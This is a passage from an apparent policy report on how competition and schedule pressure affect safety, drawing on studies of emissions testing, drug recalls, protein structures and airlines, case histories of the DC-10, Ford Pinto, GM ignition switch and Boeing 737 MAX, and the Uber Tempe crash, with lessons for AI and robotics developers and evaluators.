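Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. Instead, players chose Unsafe about equally often in the two groups, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

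The rules of the game may partly explain the first failure. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who does the same gets half the prize, worth 50. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize unless there is a setback. The risk of a setback is only 10% even when the maximum is 90%, so the expected prize rises to 90. When the maximum is 60%, it rises to about 93. Because even a tiny lead won the whole prize, the difference in maximum risk between the two groups hardly affected whether choosing Unsafe once was worthwhile.

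Fernández Domingos and Han also explored the data for other patterns. Findings from this kind of exploration are more likely to be accidents of the sample than are findings that confirm a registered prediction. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

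The evidence that players took more risk when they fell behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

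If the copying is real, a single careless company could lower standards across a whole market. But Fernández Domingos and Han gave every player a rival, so they cannot tell whether people would have been more careful alone. They also warn that one player's move may not cause the next, since both depend on everything that happened earlier in the game. And the players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI or robotics company can also endanger other people.

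### When customers want the rules bent

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations cannot compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail.

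Leniency is profitable for testing stations because most also repair cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. A regular customer might spend over $2,000 a year on service and repairs, about half of which is profit for the garage. Lenient testing benefits drivers and garages, but it exposes the public to more air pollution.

Bennett and colleagues found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more rival meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The estimate rose to 0.09 points when the researchers adjusted for each car's age, model and mileage and the station's neighbourhood. The first nearby rival had about three times the effect of a typical one, and the pass rate kept rising until there were about six rivals.

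The researchers could not watch anyone cheat, and crowded areas might differ from quiet ones in other ways. But three further comparisons point to competition for customers:

- **Stations with no customers to lose:** Some stations test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars or a telephone company's vans. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.
- **Loyal customers:** Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch stations, and competition had no clear effect on whether their cars passed.
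- **Cars that are hard to pass dishonestly:** A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer before a test, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car has checked itself since. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators unset, while newer ones could have only one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.

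New stations, which had few regular customers and often closed within two years, responded to nearby rivals at least three times as strongly as established stations did. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers led the race to the bottom. Enforcement did not stop them, although the state audited every station at least once in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Drug companies have little choice about recalling a drug with a dangerous defect, but managers can more easily decide against a recall when the fault is less serious. Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) studied 939 drug recalls and found that severe recalls were more common, and discretionary ones less common, where competition was stronger. One reading is that competition both lowered manufacturing quality and made companies less willing to announce problems.

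Other explanations are possible, because drugs with many makers may differ from drugs with few. Still, the study shows why a count of recalls can mislead. If competition suppresses minor recalls, a crowded market may look safer than it is. The same problem affects any industry in which companies decide which faults to report.

### Rushing to be first

Speed matters most in AI development, and one of the best studies of how speed affects quality comes from biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Each team also deposits its result in a public database, along with measures of how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these measures to test whether competition lowers quality.

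They first predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only what was known about the protein beforehand. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Teams working on the higher-ranked structures were about 60% more likely to have a rival studying the same protein, finished more than two months sooner, and produced results that were 0.7 standard deviations worse.

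Promising proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein used a comparison group of publicly funded scientists whose mission was to map as many proteins as possible. These scientists had less to gain from being first, and published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. The two groups did work of similar quality on unpromising proteins, but the comparison group slowed down on promising ones while the other scientists sped up.

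The difference between the groups suggests that competition made scientists finish promising structures over four months faster, cutting the time by about 20%, and lowered the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, that drop would move an average structure down to about the 34th percentile. These estimates assume that any hidden difficulty in promising proteins affected both groups equally.

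In a more direct comparison, Hill and Stein found that teams in an actual race finished their structures about five months faster than teams that were not, but the quality of their work was almost the same. They argue that races visible in the database are a poor measure of the competition scientists feared while they were working. When they instead compared human proteins, which attract more rivals, with proteins from other species, they found that competition lowered quality. That method assumes that human proteins do not differ in other ways that affect quality.

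Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling them at random either that another team was probably working on it or that nobody was. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but they planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks on an index covering six kinds of check. The reductions were 5% to 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. Respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, but some of the time saved could also come from working harder or dropping other tasks.

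Scientists may also overestimate how much competition they face. In the survey, they estimated a 57% chance of having a rival on a project likely to appear in a mid-ranking journal, and 72% for a top journal. The database showed races for roughly 6% to 10% of structures. It misses some rivals, such as teams that gave up early, but the gap is large. When scientists can't see how far others have got, fear of being beaten may cause more hurry than actual rivals do.

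Later teams repaired most of the damage by producing better versions of the same structures. But improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, at a cost of about $120,000, so it would have been cheaper to give the first team more time. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that other teams had rushed.

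### Evidence that competition does no harm

Some studies find that competition improves conduct. Chen, Tian, Xu and Zhang found that corporate misconduct fell after tariff cuts exposed companies to more competition. Governments set tariffs, so this study is less likely than a simple comparison of industries to confuse the effects of competition with its causes. But corporate misconduct covers many things besides unsafe products, so a fall in misconduct doesn't necessarily mean that companies tested their products for longer.

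Until 1978, the government controlled American airlines' fares and routes. Flying became safer after deregulation, although critics had feared that price competition would push airlines to skimp on maintenance and training. Rose's *Fear of Flying?* reviews the evidence. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. On established airlines, accidents per departure fell by 54%, and accidents that began with an equipment failure, the kind that poor maintenance should increase, fell by 71%.

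However, flying had been getting safer for decades as technology improved. Rose found that accident rates after 1978 did not differ significantly, in level or direction, from the trend of the previous two decades. Deregulation therefore did not noticeably slow the improvement, and it probably did not cause it. Accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, possibly by chance.

Passengers on airlines that entered the market after 1978 had a 1 in 870,000 risk of death per flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. But the new airlines' figure is based on only three crashes that killed passengers, each at a different one of the 19 airlines. Studies that counted all accidents, most of which killed nobody, found that the new airlines did no worse than the established ones, and one found that they had about half as many accidents.

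Airline competition may also have saved lives on the roads, because lower fares persuaded some people to fly instead of driving. One study estimated that this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose thinks this is implausibly high, but points out that even a fifth of it would exceed the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any year of the previous decade. The same logic could apply to robots that replace more dangerous ways of doing a job. Getting self-driving cars onto the roads sooner saves lives if they are safer than human drivers, but the argument fails if a rushed version is less safe than human drivers.

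Deregulation also left safety rules in place. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to set standards for pilots, aircraft and maintenance, and to inspect airlines. At about the same time, it tightened its rules for small commuter airlines, which had a much worse safety record than large airlines. The commuter airlines' passenger death rate then fell by more than half, mostly because equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather caused fewer accidents.

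### Low profit and the number of rivals

Competition can affect safety by reducing profit, but companies also lose money for other reasons. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examines the effect of profit on safety at 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. It compares each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin avoids treating losses caused by a crash as a cause of that crash.

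More profitable airlines had fewer accidents. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that would be 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimated coefficient on profit margin is −0.969 (standard error 0.537), so the plausible range runs from about 15% fewer accidents to slightly more.

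Good management might make an airline both profitable and safe, which would produce the same pattern. Rose therefore also compared each airline with its own average over time, and the link between profit and safety became stronger and more precise. It was clearest among the smaller airlines. Among the largest, profit had no clear effect on accidents, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because the FAA watched them more closely.

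Rose's study found that lower airline profits went with more accidents, which lends some support to critics' fears about deregulation. However, it found no rise in accident risk after 1978. Companies can face many rivals without becoming less safe if they still earn enough to pay for safety. In Klein and Leffler's reputation model, quality also depends on future profit.

Higher fuel prices provide another test, since they raise costs for every airline without adding rivals. In *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, Stamolampros (2022) studied monthly records of American airline accidents and serious incidents from 1990 to 2014. When fuel prices rose by 10%, accidents and incidents were 8% to 9% more frequent three months later. Airlines also broke more workplace health and safety rules after fuel prices rose, which suggests that managers were economising on safety.

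The effect of fuel prices was statistically significant only at a delay of three months, so it could be partly chance. Stamolampros also found fewer accidents and incidents when a few airlines controlled more of the market. This result would support the view that competition harms safety, but it was not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

### Why the industries differ

Four market features help explain these results: whether buyers can see how safe the product is, who bears the harm, what companies compete on, and whether a regulator enforces a minimum standard.

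| Setting | Can buyers see safety? | Who bears most of the harm? | What do rivals compete on? | Is there an enforced minimum? | Where competition was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | They see the result and want a pass | The public | Leniency, as the state fixes prices | Yes, but easy to evade for older cars | More cars passed that should have failed |
| Drug manufacturing | Rarely | Patients | Often price | Yes for severe faults, with discretion over others | More severe recalls, fewer discretionary ones |
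| Protein structures | Other scientists can, after publication | Scientists who rely on the result | Speed | Mostly peer review | Faster and probably worse work |
| Airlines after 1978 | Only roughly | Passengers and crew | Price and service | Yes, with inspections | No detectable loss of safety |

Whether buyers can judge safety explains little by itself. Neither patients nor airline passengers can judge it well, yet the results for drugs and airlines differ. Information strengthens market discipline only when buyers want the safer product. In emissions testing, customers could see exactly what they were getting and took their business away from honest stations.

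Who bears the harm matters more. Drivers wanted lenient emissions tests because other people would breathe the fumes. Airline passengers, by contrast, want a safe flight, and airlines lose aircraft, staff and some market value in a crash. But people who would bear the harm themselves do not always choose safety. Players in the AI race experiment often chose Unsafe even though they were risking their own winnings.

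How competition affects safety depends on what companies compete on. Competing on speed directly reduces the time available for checks. Competing on price acts more slowly, by cutting the profit that pays for maintenance and training. Fixing prices does not remove the pressure on safety if companies can compete by bending the rules. Similarly, the developer of a free chatbot can't attract users with a lower price but might attract some with weaker safeguards.

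The evidence is strongest for an enforced minimum standard. Emissions-testing stations faced the same rivals whether they tested older or newer cars, but competition had almost no effect on tests of the newer cars, which were harder to manipulate. Commuter airlines became much safer after the FAA tightened their rules. These comparisons within one industry are more convincing than comparisons between industries, which differ in too many ways for four cases to show which feature matters most.

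### How closely AI and robotics match

The race between frontier AI developers most resembles the one between structural biologists. Hill and Stein name three conditions for their results to apply elsewhere: people must agree on which projects are most valuable, coming second must be a serious disadvantage, and extra time must reliably improve quality. Leading AI developers pursue similar capabilities, so the first condition probably holds. The second is less certain, because the first-mover advantage in AI may be weak. The third holds for some safety work, such as searching for ways around a model's safeguards, but testers may miss a rare fault however much extra time they have.

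A rushed AI model could be less or more harmful than a rushed protein structure. Correcting a hosted model is usually much quicker than repeating an experiment. But a poor protein structure mainly wastes researchers' time and money, whereas a faulty model can affect millions of people before anyone corrects it. AI safety also has few agreed measures of quality, unlike research on protein structures.

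Warehouse robots are closer to aircraft, because their buyers are businesses that can inspect the equipment, want to avoid injuries to their own workers, and must often meet workplace safety rules. Rose's findings suggest paying most attention to small robot makers that are losing money. Delivery robots and self-driving cars resemble emissions tests in that people other than the customer, here pedestrians and other drivers, bear much of the risk. But a collision is easier to notice and trace to a company than exhaust fumes are, so courts and regulators have more chance to respond.

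The emissions study is most relevant to the people who check AI systems and robots. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator is much like a driver choosing a garage for an emissions test. Strict evaluators may lose work to lenient ones, so more competition between them could make their reports less reliable. The New York stations that tested only their owner's vehicles had no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient. This suggests a regulator could reduce the pressure on evaluators to be lenient by assigning them to developers or by paying them from a common fund.

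## What accidents in other industries show

Inquiries and lawsuits can sometimes reveal what happened inside a company when a launch date conflicted with a safety step, because they force companies to hand over memos and test results. Statistics can show whether accidents rise with competition, but they rarely provide this kind of detail. Critics of rushed or secretive companies often cite four American cases. The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Boeing 737 MAX each competed against a particular rival aircraft. The Ford Pinto is the most famous and most disputed of the four, and the General Motors ignition switch case mainly concerns who knew what about the defect.

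### The DC-10's cargo door

In the early 1970s, McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed and Boeing were competing to sell wide-body airliners. The DC-10 and Lockheed's L-1011 were especially close rivals because both had three engines and carried similar numbers of passengers. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, many people believed the market could not support all three companies' models. A manufacturer could therefore lose sales it badly needed if a fault became public.

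The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, so hooks had to hold it shut against the air pressure inside. A motor turned the hooks around fixed spools until they could not slip back. A worker then pulled down a handle, which slid lock pins into place and closed a small vent. If the hooks had not closed fully, the vent was meant to stay open and keep the aircraft from pressurizing. But a worker who pulled hard enough could bend a rod and close the vent anyway, which made an unlocked door look locked.

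If the door then came off in flight, the cargo hold lost pressure at once while the cabin above did not. The pressure difference could break the cabin floor, which had too few vents to let the air through. The cables that controlled the tail ran through the floor beams.

A DC-10 cargo door blew off during certification tests in 1970, and the FAA ordered a correction, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. In June 1972, another came off an American Airlines flight near Windsor, Ontario. The floor partly collapsed and damaged some of the control cables, but the pilots steered with the engines and landed safely with 67 people on board. Within a month, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, sent the FAA its *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972). It recommended a door handle that would close only if the pins were in place, and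 better protection of the floor.

The FAA drafted an airworthiness directive, a public order that aircraft owners must obey. McDonnell Douglas proposed sending owners service bulletins instead, and FAA head John Shaffer accepted in what became known as a "gentleman's agreement". The encyclopedia article *DC-10 Case* points out that a directive would have drawn attention to the fault and helped Lockheed, while bulletins went only to DC-10 owners. The FAA also had a legal duty at the time to promote the aviation industry. Shaffer later defended bulletins as no less effective than directives, but Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* cites congressional records showing that several aircraft were still unmodified eight months later.

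Two weeks after the Windsor accident, Dan Applegate wrote a memo warning that successive decisions had eroded the door's basic safety, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*. Applegate was an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage and its doors. He thought doors would inevitably open in flight over the following 20 years, and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers did not pass the warning to McDonnell Douglas, partly because they feared Convair would have to pay for a redesign.

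On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 took off from Paris for London with its rear cargo door not fully latched. The motor had not pushed the door's hooks all the way round, and a badly adjusted switch had turned off the cockpit warning light. The door blew out at about 11,000 feet, the floor collapsed and the pilots lost control. All 346 people on board died.

Investigators found that the aircraft lacked a support plate meant to stop anyone from forcing the handle. One of the bulletins had called for this plate, and McDonnell Douglas's records wrongly showed it as fitted. The FAA doubts that a directive would have prevented the crash, since the same records might have made the aircraft appear to comply.

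Within four days of the crash, the FAA made the changes to the door compulsory. In 1975, it ordered manufacturers to make the cabin floors of the DC-10, L-1011, Boeing 747 and Airbus A300 better able to survive a sudden loss of pressure. But it did not review the cargo doors on other airliners until 1989, after a door tore off a United Airlines 747 and nine passengers died.

The case complicates the argument that the threat of lost sales keeps companies careful. That threat gives a company a reason to fix a fault, but also a reason to keep quiet about it in the meantime. McDonnell Douglas never officially explained why it opposed the directive, and *Time* could only suggest that it wanted to avoid bad publicity for a new aircraft. The rivalry with Lockheed makes this explanation plausible, but it is still an inference. There is even less evidence that the race led engineers to choose a weak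 door.

### The Ford Pinto's fuel tank

Ford designed the Pinto to compete with small imported cars such as the Volkswagen Beetle, and began selling it in 1970. In 1980, the law professor Richard Epstein reported the accusation that Ford had hurried the Pinto to market while holding its weight under 2,000 pounds and its price under $2,000. In "Pinto Madness", the 1977 *Mother Jones* article that made the car notorious, the journalist Mark Dowie wrote that Ford allowed about 25 months for development instead of the usual 43, and started making the factory tools before it had finished designing the car. Any design change after a bad crash test would then have meant altering the tools too.

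The Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle with little space to absorb an impact, so a rear-end collision could push the tank onto the axle and puncture it. In 1972, this happened to a Pinto that had stalled on a California freeway. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns.

In the resulting lawsuit, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, jurors heard that Ford's prototypes had leaked fuel in crash tests at about 20 miles per hour, and that improvements costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank at up to 34 to 38 miles per hour. A former Ford executive testified that senior managers knew about the weakness when they approved production. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

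In 1973, Ford produced a calculation like the one in the popular account, in which the company found that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than spending $11 per car to prevent them. Its analysts put the cost of the $11 change at $137 million for 12.5 million vehicles, and the benefit at $49.5 million, mostly from preventing 180 deaths valued at $200,000 each.

But the legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991) that Ford had prepared the analysis for a rule that NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, was considering, not for a decision about the Pinto's tank. The analysis covered fuel leaks when vehicles rolled over, not when another car hit them from behind, and it included other companies' vehicles. The value it used for a life came from NHTSA. The Pinto had been on sale for more than two years by then.

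Schwartz also corrected Dowie's estimate that at least 500 people had burned to death in Pintos, putting the number of deaths in rear-end fires at 27. In 1975 and 1976, Pintos made up 1.9% of cars on American roads and were involved in 1.9% of fatal accidents with a fire. Schwartz found that the car's overall death rate was similar to or lower than those of other small cars, but that it did somewhat worse than average for fatal fires after rear-end collisions, the danger at issue in the lawsuit.

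In 1978, under pressure from NHTSA, Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars to fit a shield around the fuel tank. By then, new cars had to pass a federal rear-impact test that had not existed when Ford designed the Pinto. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto fire, but a jury acquitted the company in 1980.

The Pinto's overall safety record was no worse than those of its competitors, which suggests that haste did not make the car unusually dangerous in general. Ford did know about a weakness in the fuel tank and did not pay for an inexpensive improvement, but the short schedule is only one possible reason. The limits on price and weight also discouraged changes, and other American cars had tanks in the same position. The Pinto is therefore better evidence that a company may neglect a fault its customers can't see than that a race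 to market caused the fault.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling small cars because a knock or a heavy key ring could turn off the ignition while the car was moving. This stopped the engine, disabled the power steering, and could keep the airbags from inflating in a crash. About 2.6 million cars had the faulty switch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken 11 years. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed more than 41 million documents.

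The engineer responsible, Ray DeGiorgio, had approved the switch in 2002 although it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. When drivers complained that their cars stalled, GM treated the problem as an inconvenience rather than a safety defect. Managers therefore weighed any repair against its cost, and they rejected several proposals in 2005.

*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a committee that included engineers from different vehicle systems so that they could spot when a fault in one part affected another. But GM's staff did not realise for years that a stalled engine could disable the airbags. The former prosecutors' association NAFUSA recounts in *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) that so many committees had considered the ignition switch that Valukas could not work out who had made the decisions.

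In 2006, DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. This hid the change from people outside GM and from the company's own investigators. The investigators could see that the airbag failures were concentrated in older cars, but DeGiorgio told them the switch had not changed.

People outside GM were the first to connect the ignition switch to the airbag failures. In 2007, Wisconsin state trooper Keith Young investigated a fatal crash and concluded that the ignition had slipped out of position and disabled the airbags. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), Young used drivers' complaints to regulators and a bulletin about the switch that GM had sent to dealers. A team from Indiana University reached the same conclusion that year. GM had an electronic copy of Young's report in its files from 2007, but none of the engineers investigating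 the switches reported seeing it until 2014.

GM's lawyers had begun to see claims related to the switch by early 2006, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that some lawyers later failed to act on warnings that the company might have to pay punitive damages. GM meanwhile settled claims on confidential terms, which made it harder for one victim's lawyer to use what another had learned, as in the settlement model described earlier.

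A lawsuit over Brooke Melton's death in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010 exposed the hidden change, which GM's own investigators had missed. An expert working for Melton's family took apart an old switch and a newer one and found that they differed, although they had the same part number. The family's lawyer confronted DeGiorgio with this in April 2013. GM settled the case confidentially that September, and the public did not learn of the danger until the recall started five months later.

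In 2014, GM linked 13 deaths to the switch. Its compensation fund, which used a broader standard of proof, later accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM dismissed 15 employees, and in 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle a federal criminal case over its failure to disclose the defect.

Valukas found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, but he was chairman of a law firm that worked for GM. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called the report "a corporate defense against criminal charges". In a separate *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the group complained that Valukas had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to NHTSA about the recalled cars. These claims weren't necessarily all due to the switch, but they show that NHTSA had information it could have followed up. In 2007, it had decided not to open a formal investigation into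 the cars' airbag failures.

Secrecy clearly delayed the discovery of the fault, and the unchanged part number is the best evidence. But GM also failed to read reports it already had, and NHTSA did not pursue the reports it received. A disclosure rule would have helped only if someone had been looking for the pattern. The case provides little evidence about competition, because cost and confusion delayed the repair and no rival's product launch obviously contributed.

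### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with engines that promised to be up to 15% more fuel-efficient. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces Boeing's response through about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its account of the first year includes these events:

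- In January 2011, the head of Boeing's airliner business, James Albaugh, told employees that the company would probably not put new engines on the 737. Albaugh expected Boeing to design a new small aircraft instead.
- That spring, American Airlines told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. It had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade.
- In July, American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. It also agreed to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with new engines.
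- In August, Boeing announced the re-engined 737, which became the MAX.
- In December, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737.

One analyst estimated that new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to $391 million. Other airlines also wanted to avoid retraining costs.

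The larger engines, in their new position, made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could move part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when there was no need.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS, an automated flight-control feature of the 737 MAX, activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The rules did not require it to tell the FAA, airlines or their pilots, and a US House committee found no evidence that it did.

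The committee also found records that link the handling of MCAS to training and cost. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The same year, managers rejected a backup speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to a requirement for simulator training. Boeing had also cut 2,000 hours from its testing of the aircraft's electronics in 2012.

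In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing's chief engineer for the project approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

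The FAA lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf whether aircraft meet its rules. At least four of these employees knew about the 10-second test, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. Another asked in 2015 whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure". Their position resembles that of an emissions tester whose customer wants a pass, except that Boeing is also their employer.

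On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX leaving Jakarta triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down. The pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after regulators in China, Europe and Canada had done so.

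Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly. It also recommended simulator training, which it had spent years trying to avoid. By December 2020, the FAA had allowed the aircraft to return to service. That month, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and giving the agency more control over company employees who act on its behalf. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

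The crashes had already cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, about 50 times the largest possible discount to Southwest. If that discount had been the only benefit of avoiding simulator training, the risk would have been worth taking only if it raised the chance of such a loss by less than about two percentage points. The actual benefit was larger because other airlines also wanted to avoid the training. But the comparison suggests that Boeing either greatly underestimated the danger or never weighed it against the savings, and market discipline can't prevent an accident if decision-makers don't recognise the risk.

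### How much four disasters can prove

All four products are famous because people died. A company that rushes a product without causing an accident seldom faces an inquiry, so nobody collects its memos or counts the tests it skipped. Without those cases, researchers cannot calculate how much rushing adds to the risk of an accident.

Schedule pressure is also very common. If 80% of new products were developed under tight deadlines, and deadlines had no effect on safety, there would still be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that four disasters chosen at random all involved tight deadlines. The House committee found a countdown clock in a Boeing conference room, but that is weak evidence that deadlines cause disasters unless such clocks are less common in projects that did not end in disaster.

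Warnings are similarly hard to judge after a crash, because engineers on a large project raise many concerns, most of which come to nothing, and investigators search for the one that came true. Applegate's memo is stronger evidence than most because it was written after an earlier accident and described the later failure in advance. Some of the emails about MCAS are more ambiguous, because Boeing's test pilots discussed the concerns at the time and sincerely disagreed with them.

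Management and regulation are rival explanations in each case. Some former Boeing employees blame the company's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, because they say financial goals displaced engineering afterward. The House committee also describes battery fires on the Boeing 787, which regulators grounded in 2013. Investigators of those fires found weak FAA oversight and mistaken safety assumptions, much like those behind the MAX crashes. The 787 was a completely new design, so Boeing might have made serious mistakes even if it had ignored the A320neo and built a new small aircraft.

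The history of cargo doors also suggests that manufacturers and regulators can be slow to fix a hazard even without a sales race. A door on a Pan Am 747 opened in flight in 1987, and investigators of the fatal United accident two years later criticised Boeing and the FAA for not acting sooner. The 747 had no direct competitor of its size at the time. The 1975 order on cabin floors covered every manufacturer's wide-body aircraft, so the weak floor can't have been unique to the company that was racing Lockheed.

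Comparing Boeing with Airbus helps to separate the effect of competition from a company's own choices. Airbus also put new engines on an old design, and the A320neo has had no comparable crashes. Airbus had an easier task because the A320 stands higher off the ground, which left more room for large engines. Boeing was under pressure to respond quickly with an aircraft that was harder to adapt. Competition can explain why Boeing put new engines on the 737, but not why MCAS used a single sensor.

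McDonnell Douglas used bulletins instead of a public order, GM kept an old part number, and Boeing left a system out of a manual. None of them needed trade secret law to keep these hazards from the public. The cases support the claim that secrecy reduces outside scrutiny, but a reform limited to trade secrets would not have prevented most of this concealment.

The 737 MAX provides the best evidence that a rival's move changed a safety decision. Boeing's plans are on record before and after the Airbus orders, and they changed within seven months. The promise to Southwest then gave the company a financial reason to avoid simulator training, and the 2013 minutes show employees playing down MCAS to limit certification and training requirements. The evidence about the choice to use a single sensor is weaker, because no document the committee describes links it to Airbus or to the training goal.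 The DC-10 provides the next-best evidence. The agreement with the FAA protected McDonnell Douglas from publicity that could have helped Lockheed, but nobody has produced a document in which the company gives that as its reason.

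## What has happened in automated vehicles and robots

Developers of self-driving cars and humanoid robots are still competing to be first, so their record is more directly relevant to AI than the history of airliners. Most of the evidence concerns five companies. Investigators examined serious crashes involving cars from Uber and Cruise. Waymo and Tesla both tried to keep parts of their safety filings from the public. A former safety manager has accused Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, of putting speed ahead of safety.

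### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was in control of the car, a Volvo XC90, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's own data:

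- At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, but the software classified her as a vehicle.
- Over the next four seconds, the classification switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each switch erased the record of where she had been, so the software could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks.
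- At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that a false alarm would not cause a violent stop. It gave the operator no warning during that second.
- At 0.2 seconds, the wait ended. The car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and began to slow down gently.

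The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked at the system's maximum rate starting 1.2 seconds before impact, and the brakes had taken full effect at once, it would have reached her at about 17 mph.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

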